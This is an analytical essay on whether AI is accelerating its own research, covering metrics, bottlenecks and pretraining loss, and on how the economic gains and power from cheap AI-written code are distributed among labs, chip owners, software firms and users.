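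The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. That would make the return to research about 2.1 (ln 10 / ln 3) and lower the threshold to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would exceed it. The gain per point is probably also rising, because recent models help researchers much more than early ones did. Given these numbers, AI research may already have crossed the threshold, but it more likely hasn't.

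### Measures of AI's share in research

In its October 2026 filing to go public, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, up from over 80% in May and a few per cent in January 2025. But an engineer who used to write 100 lines and now approves 1,000 hasn't necessarily made ten times as much progress. According to METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa of METR argued that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in merged code per person implies that coding agents alone more than doubled what individual researchers get done.

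Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from 1% in March, meaning that Claude did this work with only high-level human supervision. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If people would otherwise have done this work, giving it to Claude lets the same staff complete about 35% more work (1/0.74 ≈ 1.35). The effect on progress could be smaller, because AI may have taken the least important quarter of the work, or larger, because AI also helps people with the rest.

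METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI had sped up progress itself. METR had unusual access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. According to Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration to AI.

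Tadepalli thinks the true share is below 50%. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour alone makes progress 46% faster, while doubling both labour and chips makes it 100% faster. Tadepalli's accounting is the right one for the software feedback loop, which has to work with a fixed number of chips, even if AI indirectly caused the gain from the extra chips by making them worth buying.

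In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Davidson argues that extra labour has already sped up research about twofold without computing running short, and that this rules out the strictest bottleneck theories. But if computing grew at the same time, the speed-up is weak evidence of what extra labour can do without more computing. Davidson still thinks a shortage could slow research later.

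Another possible explanation for the doubling of Anthropic's pace of progress in late 2025 is reinforcement learning, without any help from AI in the research. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the writer nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's pace also doubled in 2024, when agents were too weak to have caused it. The usual explanation is that OpenAI had begun using reinforcement learning to train models to reason, and the same training may have produced its gains later at Anthropic. Epoch AI found the 2024 acceleration on three of four measures. The exception was a coding benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a set-up that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on. This supports nostalgebraist's account of 2024, but it can't settle what happened at Anthropic, because coding agents also became much more useful around late 2025.

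### Why did pretraining loss fall faster?

*Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model, before any reinforcement learning, predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record so that AI developers could compare their progress and base shared safety standards on it.

The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to it. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability a model typically gives to the correct next piece of text used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises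 by about 17%.

The timing is consistent with AI having begun to speed up its own development, but human research could also explain it. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, solved the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated human research at once. OpenAI's president had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but thinks this should be the default explanation until there is a better one.

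A rough calculation suggests that catching up explains only part of the speedup. Nine months at the new rate lowers the loss by 0.117, while two lost years at the old rate would account for 0.044, a bit more than a third of that. But the old rate includes the stalled years, so OpenAI's normal pace may have been higher and the backlog larger. If the loss keeps falling this fast through 2027, a backlog will be a much less convincing explanation.

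The loss also leaves out a lot. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and pointed out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. A lower loss can come from more chips, better data, better algorithms or a mixture, whether people or AI found the improvements. To separate these causes, outsiders would need to know how much computing went into each model, which the labs rarely publish.

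### Chips, power, data and waiting

A lab can start using a new algorithm the day it is developed, while a chip factory takes years to build. The world's stock of AI computing has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, but that growth needs money, electricity and permission to build. Developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. If computing grew more slowly, each lab would have to get more of its progress from software, and the outcome would depend even more on who owned the existing chips.

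Training runs also take time, three months or more for the longest, and faster thinking doesn't shorten them. If a new generation of models takes six months, half for research and half for training, then cutting the research to a single day only about doubles the pace. Labs can partly work around this by training a finished model further or by finding methods that need shorter runs.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines this limit mathematically. In the basic equation, any growth that keeps speeding up reaches infinity at a definite date, because each improvement feeds back instantly. If each round of improvement takes time, growth can reach infinity only if the rounds shrink towards zero length, which Ord thinks very unlikely. Ord finds it plausible that growth would instead climb from the speed of human research to a much higher steady rate, then level off as the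 software neared some limit.

This limit would still allow very fast progress. If every generation doubled *S* and took three months, *S* would grow sixteenfold in a year.

Labs could also run out of data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the methods and text collections of different years. Better data between 2019 and 2025 cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. AI agents can select data well because they can train a small model on each selection and compare the scores. But the amount of text on the internet is limited, and careful selection may matter less for large models. Patel and Han did not test whether text written by AI can make up for the limited supply.

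### Would the gains reach robotics and science?

AI will probably speed up the most checkable parts of AI research first, so progress could spurt and then stall. The kernels that run on AI chips are easy to test and time, but if they already use half of a chip's capacity, perfect kernels would only double the speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help less with designing new model architectures, where testing an idea takes far more resources.

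They also distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind, so it could produce AI that is extraordinary at coding, mathematics and some computational chemistry but not much better at running a company. Ord similarly argues that even with unlimited computing, it isn't clear that current methods would succeed where no algorithm can rate the results. If they wouldn't, the premise that skill at checkable tasks doesn't carry over to other tasks would be partly right, even after an explosion in AI research.

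But AI researchers might also discover better ways of learning. If a new method let a model learn a physical task from ten demonstrations instead of ten thousand, slow and costly feedback would be a much smaller obstacle, and progress could spread to robots and laboratories that had too little data before. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a discovery possible. If it happened, the closed-domain argument would fail in the fields where it now looks strongest.

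Robots would also ease the limit on chips if they could build data centres and chip factories. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research leads to explosive growth, even though some tasks remain hard to automate. Automating hardware research would start slowly. Ord lists designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines among the feedback loops that take decades, and people would have to build the factories that make the first robots.

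In science, the gains would depend on how long experiments take. Even if an AI could design a drug in an afternoon, testing it could still require a trial that follows patients for two years. Better AI might reduce the number of trials needed by predicting which drugs will fail. Chan and colleagues point out that the delay could also be dangerous. AI could speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time.

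## Who gains when code becomes cheap?

When code becomes cheap, most of the money goes to people who have something that code needs and AI can't easily supply, such as chips, customers or a licence. In 2026 the clearest winners were chip makers, AI labs and the investors in both. Users have probably gained too, but this has hardly shown up yet in national output or company profits. A large income doesn't always bring power, and some people with a great deal of power over software earn nothing from it.

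### Why income moves to whatever is still scarce

Take the earlier example of a company that combines code with human review, using Demirer and colleagues' elasticity of substitution of 0.25 (so *ρ* is −3). If the company pays for each input according to what a little more of it would add to output, code's share of the income is

*θ* × *A*^*ρ* / [*θ* × *A*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]

where *A* is again the growth in code and *θ* is code's starting share, here 0.5. When the amount of code doubles, output rises by 21%, but code's share of the income falls from 50% to 11%. Whoever supplies the code earns 73% less in total than before. The reviewers earn more than twice as much for the same work.

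This happens whenever the elasticity is below 1. If AI then learns to review code too, the income shifts to the next scarce thing, which might be computing power or customers.

Cheaper code also leads people to use more software. If the price of a program halves and its use triples, total spending rises by half (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). Economists call demand *price-elastic* when a price cut raises total spending. Narayanan and Kapoor think demand for software is highly price-elastic, whereas demand for food is limited by how much people can eat. The history of programming jobs fits this view. In *Coding Agents as a Continuation of the Normal Technological Development*, DeLong points out that the number of American programmers grew about fivefold between 1995 and 2025, while their tools became much more productive.

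When a price cut raises total spending, the seller keeps the extra money only if rivals can't copy the product. Suppose a company sells 1,000 licences at £100 each, for £100,000 a year. If it alone halves its price and use triples, it takes £150,000. But if anyone can have AI write an equivalent program, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of serving a customer, say £5. If demand kept responding at the same rate, use would grow about 115-fold and spending nearly sixfold, to £577,000. Demand probably wouldn't keep responding that strongly to such a large price cut, but however much customers spent, all of it would go on servers and support, leaving the seller no profit.

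### What the winner owns

In *Profiting From Technological Innovation*, the economist David Teece (1986) tried to explain why inventors so often lose out to imitators. He argued that when a product is easy to copy, the profits may go to the owners of *complementary assets*, the other things a business needs to sell it, such as factories, distribution and after-sales service.

Teece's later version, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, includes the example of EMI, the British company that invented the CAT scanner, which takes X-ray images of slices of the body. EMI introduced the scanner in the United States in 1973, lost the lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth year. By contrast, IBM introduced a personal computer in 1981 that nobody considered technically advanced, and sold more than half a million by the end of 1984.

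Teece distinguishes tight protection, as with the secret formula for Coca-Cola, from loose protection, as with the simplex algorithm. The algorithm is a mathematical method for finding the best way to allocate resources, and anyone can use it once it is known. Ordinary code used to fall in between, because copying a large program took years of work. AI has moved much of it towards loose protection.

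Teece also distinguishes generic assets, such as a factory that can make any running shoe, from specialised ones, such as a port rebuilt for container ships. Generic assets are usually easy to find, so their owners have little bargaining power. AI chips are generic, since they can run any company's model, but their owners have gained enormously because the chips are scarce.

### AI labs

The leading labs are fairly well protected because they keep their best models on their own servers, where customers can use them without seeing how they work. Investors put a high value on that protection. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 19 November and ended its first day of trading worth roughly $1.75 trillion (ABC News (2026), in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). Two early investors, Menlo and Lightspeed, ended the week with stakes of about $25 billion each (Dina (2026), in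 *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*). By 4 December the shares were 45% above the offer price, valuing the company at about $2.2 trillion.

But a lab's lead doesn't last long. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models six months old or less, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). In October, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in hacking ability by about six months. If the gap is similar for other work, Anthropic earns most of its money from each model before a free open-weight model catches up, and has to keep producing new models.

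OpenAI's revenue growth reportedly stalled in the autumn after a single weak release, GPT-6.2. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal target. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) adds that revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters, and that the company made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its last quarter. These figures come from leaks, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it calculates its annual rate.

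Most of the pressure so far comes from other labs rather than from open models. A Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), cites a March survey in which fewer than 6% of consumers who used AI used open models. But it also reports large recent gains for open models on services that let heavy users switch between models, which may be an early sign of a wider shift.

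The labs also owe much of their future income to their computing suppliers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it had on hand. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, attaches a "$441 billion asterisk" to the business, so the total apparently depends on what is counted. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers have made no matching commitment and can leave at any time.

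### Owners of chips and data centres

Those commitments are income for the companies that supply the computing. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, roughly two thirds of it for chips and other equipment. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) calculates that seven companies involved in the build-out account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of all listed American companies since ChatGPT appeared. The value of those seven more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half.

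China's position shows that money and electricity are not enough to secure computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes one of the country's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. It cost about $6.4 billion and draws 170 megawatts, or about $38 billion per gigawatt, which is close to the American figure. Yet it has the computing power of only about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which Epoch AI puts at about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

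Huawei can't get enough advanced memory, and its chips do less computing with each gigabyte they have. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing from each gigabyte, so its total computing output is about 200 times Huawei's. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead to shrink to 11 times in memory but grow to nine times in computing per gigabyte, so its output would still be about 100 times Huawei's.

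Elsewhere, supply is growing quickly. The capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, today's largest site will have an eighth of the record capacity in 21 months. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the five largest builders will invest more than $800 billion in 2026. That would exceed what their operations bring in for the first time, so they are relying more on outside finance.

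Chip owners therefore need the labs to keep growing. On the day news of OpenAI's revenue came out, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, fell 12%. Nvidia's fell 8%, though its chief executive had also just faced a difficult Senate hearing.

### Established software companies

Companies that sell software should be the most likely to suffer when code becomes cheap. 404 Media reported that by October 2026 people had used AI to write mostly working clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office products. Investors have been nervous all year. *Salesforce Aktie* (2026), a German market report from late November, says that Salesforce had lost 16% of its value in a week and ServiceNow almost 43% since January. Both companies sell software that other businesses run on.

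But both companies reported strong quarterly sales in August, and their shares jumped (Sirois, 2026, *AI Isn't Eating SaaS*). Henriques (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, called the earlier sell-off a misguided panic. Share prices depend on guesses about profits many years ahead, so the investors who sold could still be right about the 2030s even if customers are staying for now.

Software prices have also risen, according to Carollo and colleagues, perhaps partly because companies have added AI features. The increase is evidence against the idea that AI-written rivals are already forcing prices down. Even if a rival copies a program, a company that switches to the copy has to move its records, retrain its staff and find somebody to call when the program fails. The established seller already has the records, trained users and support staff, which are complementary assets in Teece's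 sense.

Companies with less of this protection have done worse. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Chegg, which sold homework help, and Stack Overflow, which answered programmers' questions, both laid off staff after AI reduced demand for their products. Users could put their questions straight to a chatbot, so nobody had to copy the companies' code.

### Banks, dentists and everyone else

A bank's licence and a dentist's patients are harder to reproduce than software. Some investors are therefore buying ordinary businesses, such as dental and accounting practices, and rebuilding them around AI. They pay for the customers and expect the software to be cheap. Narayanan and Kapoor, who describe the trend, warn that it may be hype. They also note that most software engineers already work outside the software industry, so cheaper code should lower costs directly for banks, shops and manufacturers.

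The national figures show very little of this so far. Furman estimates that building data centres has raised American output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. The effect is small because most of the equipment is imported. Above-trend spending on data centres reached 1.3% of GDP, but imports made up about 1 percentage point of that. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites productivity growth of just 0.07% in the year to March 2026, after adjusting for how hard companies were working their existing staff and machines.

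In McKinsey's 2026 survey, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. This could mean that AI isn't achieving much in most companies, or that competition is forcing companies to pass the gains on to customers. If every accounting firm cuts its costs by 10% and then its fees by the same amount, the firms' profits don't rise but their clients pay less. The rise in software prices counts against this second explanation, at least in the software industry.

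Economists disagree about whether ordinary people have gained. Paul Krugman argued in autumn 2026 that AI does nothing for most Americans. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, replied that construction jobs and construction workers' real wages have risen since 2022, and that Krugman had largely ignored the benefits to consumers. But the construction jobs come from building data centres and would disappear if the building stopped. The gains from cheap code itself are harder to see, partly because GDP doesn't count the time people save by using tools they made in an afternoon.

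### Income is not the same as power

A company can have a large market share without much hold over its customers. Its hold depends more on how much they would lose without the company, how long they would need to replace it, and whether it could cut them off.

Suppose two suppliers each earn $10 million a year from the same bank. One provides a program for taking meeting notes. Without it, the bank would lose $20,000 a day for the ten days it takes to install another, or $200,000 in all. The other handles the bank's payments. Losing that service would cost the bank $2 million a day for the 200 days it takes to replace it, or $400 million. The second supplier could do 2,000 times as much damage by leaving, even though both earn the same amount.

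| | Income in 2026 | How easily could users switch? | Could it cut them off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI lab | High revenue, uncertain profits | Easily, while rivals are about as good | Yes, at once |
| Leading chip maker | Very high | With difficulty, since rivals make too few good chips | Only from new chips |
| Data centre owner | High, with very heavy spending | Slowly, while capacity is short | Yes, within its contracts |
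| Established business software company | Steady sales, weak share prices | Slowly, because records and habits are tied to the program | Yes, if it runs the program on its own servers |
| Volunteer who maintains a widely used library | Usually none | Slowly, if thousands of packages need it | No, but a bad update could break their programs |

By this measure, AI labs have less power over their customers than one would expect from their valuations. A programmer who dislikes GPT-6.2 can switch to a Claude model the same day. Labs can't change their own suppliers as quickly, and Anthropic even uses a data centre, Colossus 1, that belongs to its rival SpaceXAI. The labs' power over customers could grow if companies accumulate AI-written code that their own staff don't understand, especially if only one lab's model can maintain it.

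Some kinds of power bring in no income. An unreleased Anthropic model had no paying customers, yet it turned several flaws into working attacks on the main browsers and operating systems. Many of the most influential Python packages depend on a single maintainer, who is often unpaid. Governments can decide who may buy chips without selling any themselves, as Huawei's shortage of advanced memory shows.

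### Does cheap code spread power or concentrate it?

The gains from cheap code may spread widely because people no longer need a team of programmers to get software made. One engineer rebuilt most of the Next.js interface for about $1,100. A small charity can now have its own booking system, and a company that dislikes its supplier's terms can more credibly threaten to write a replacement. Open-weight models strengthen this argument because nobody can switch off a downloaded copy.

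Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people without software skills will take over the work. People made the same prediction about FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL, and each time the hard part was judgement rather than the language. They cite a study of developers who volunteered to share their sessions with coding agents. When people let the agent write code without checking it, that code introduced vulnerabilities at nine times the rate of code written by humans alone. Building an app also doesn't bring it users, as the flat use of new apps shows.

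The gains could concentrate in a few hands because everyone who builds software with AI depends on a model and the chips to run it. A handful of companies train the best models, and a few people control some of those companies. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that its founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share. A lab could also keep its best model for its own use. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

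Owning chips is still an advantage when models are free. Suppose each chip runs ten copies of the same downloaded model. A company that rents 100 chips at $2 an hour each pays about $1.75 million a year to run 1,000 copies. The owner of a data centre the size of Colossus 2 could run about 12 million equally skilled copies, 12,000 times as many.

The advantage of running more agents depends on the work. The charity needs one agent for an afternoon, and a million more wouldn't give it a better booking system. Numbers matter much more in a contest. The first to find a flaw in a widely used program can exploit it or fix it before anyone else, and the lab that can run the most experiments is likely to improve its models fastest. Cheap code therefore spreads power by making small organisations more independent in their everyday work, but it also widens the lead of the largest owners of computing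 in cyber operations and AI research.
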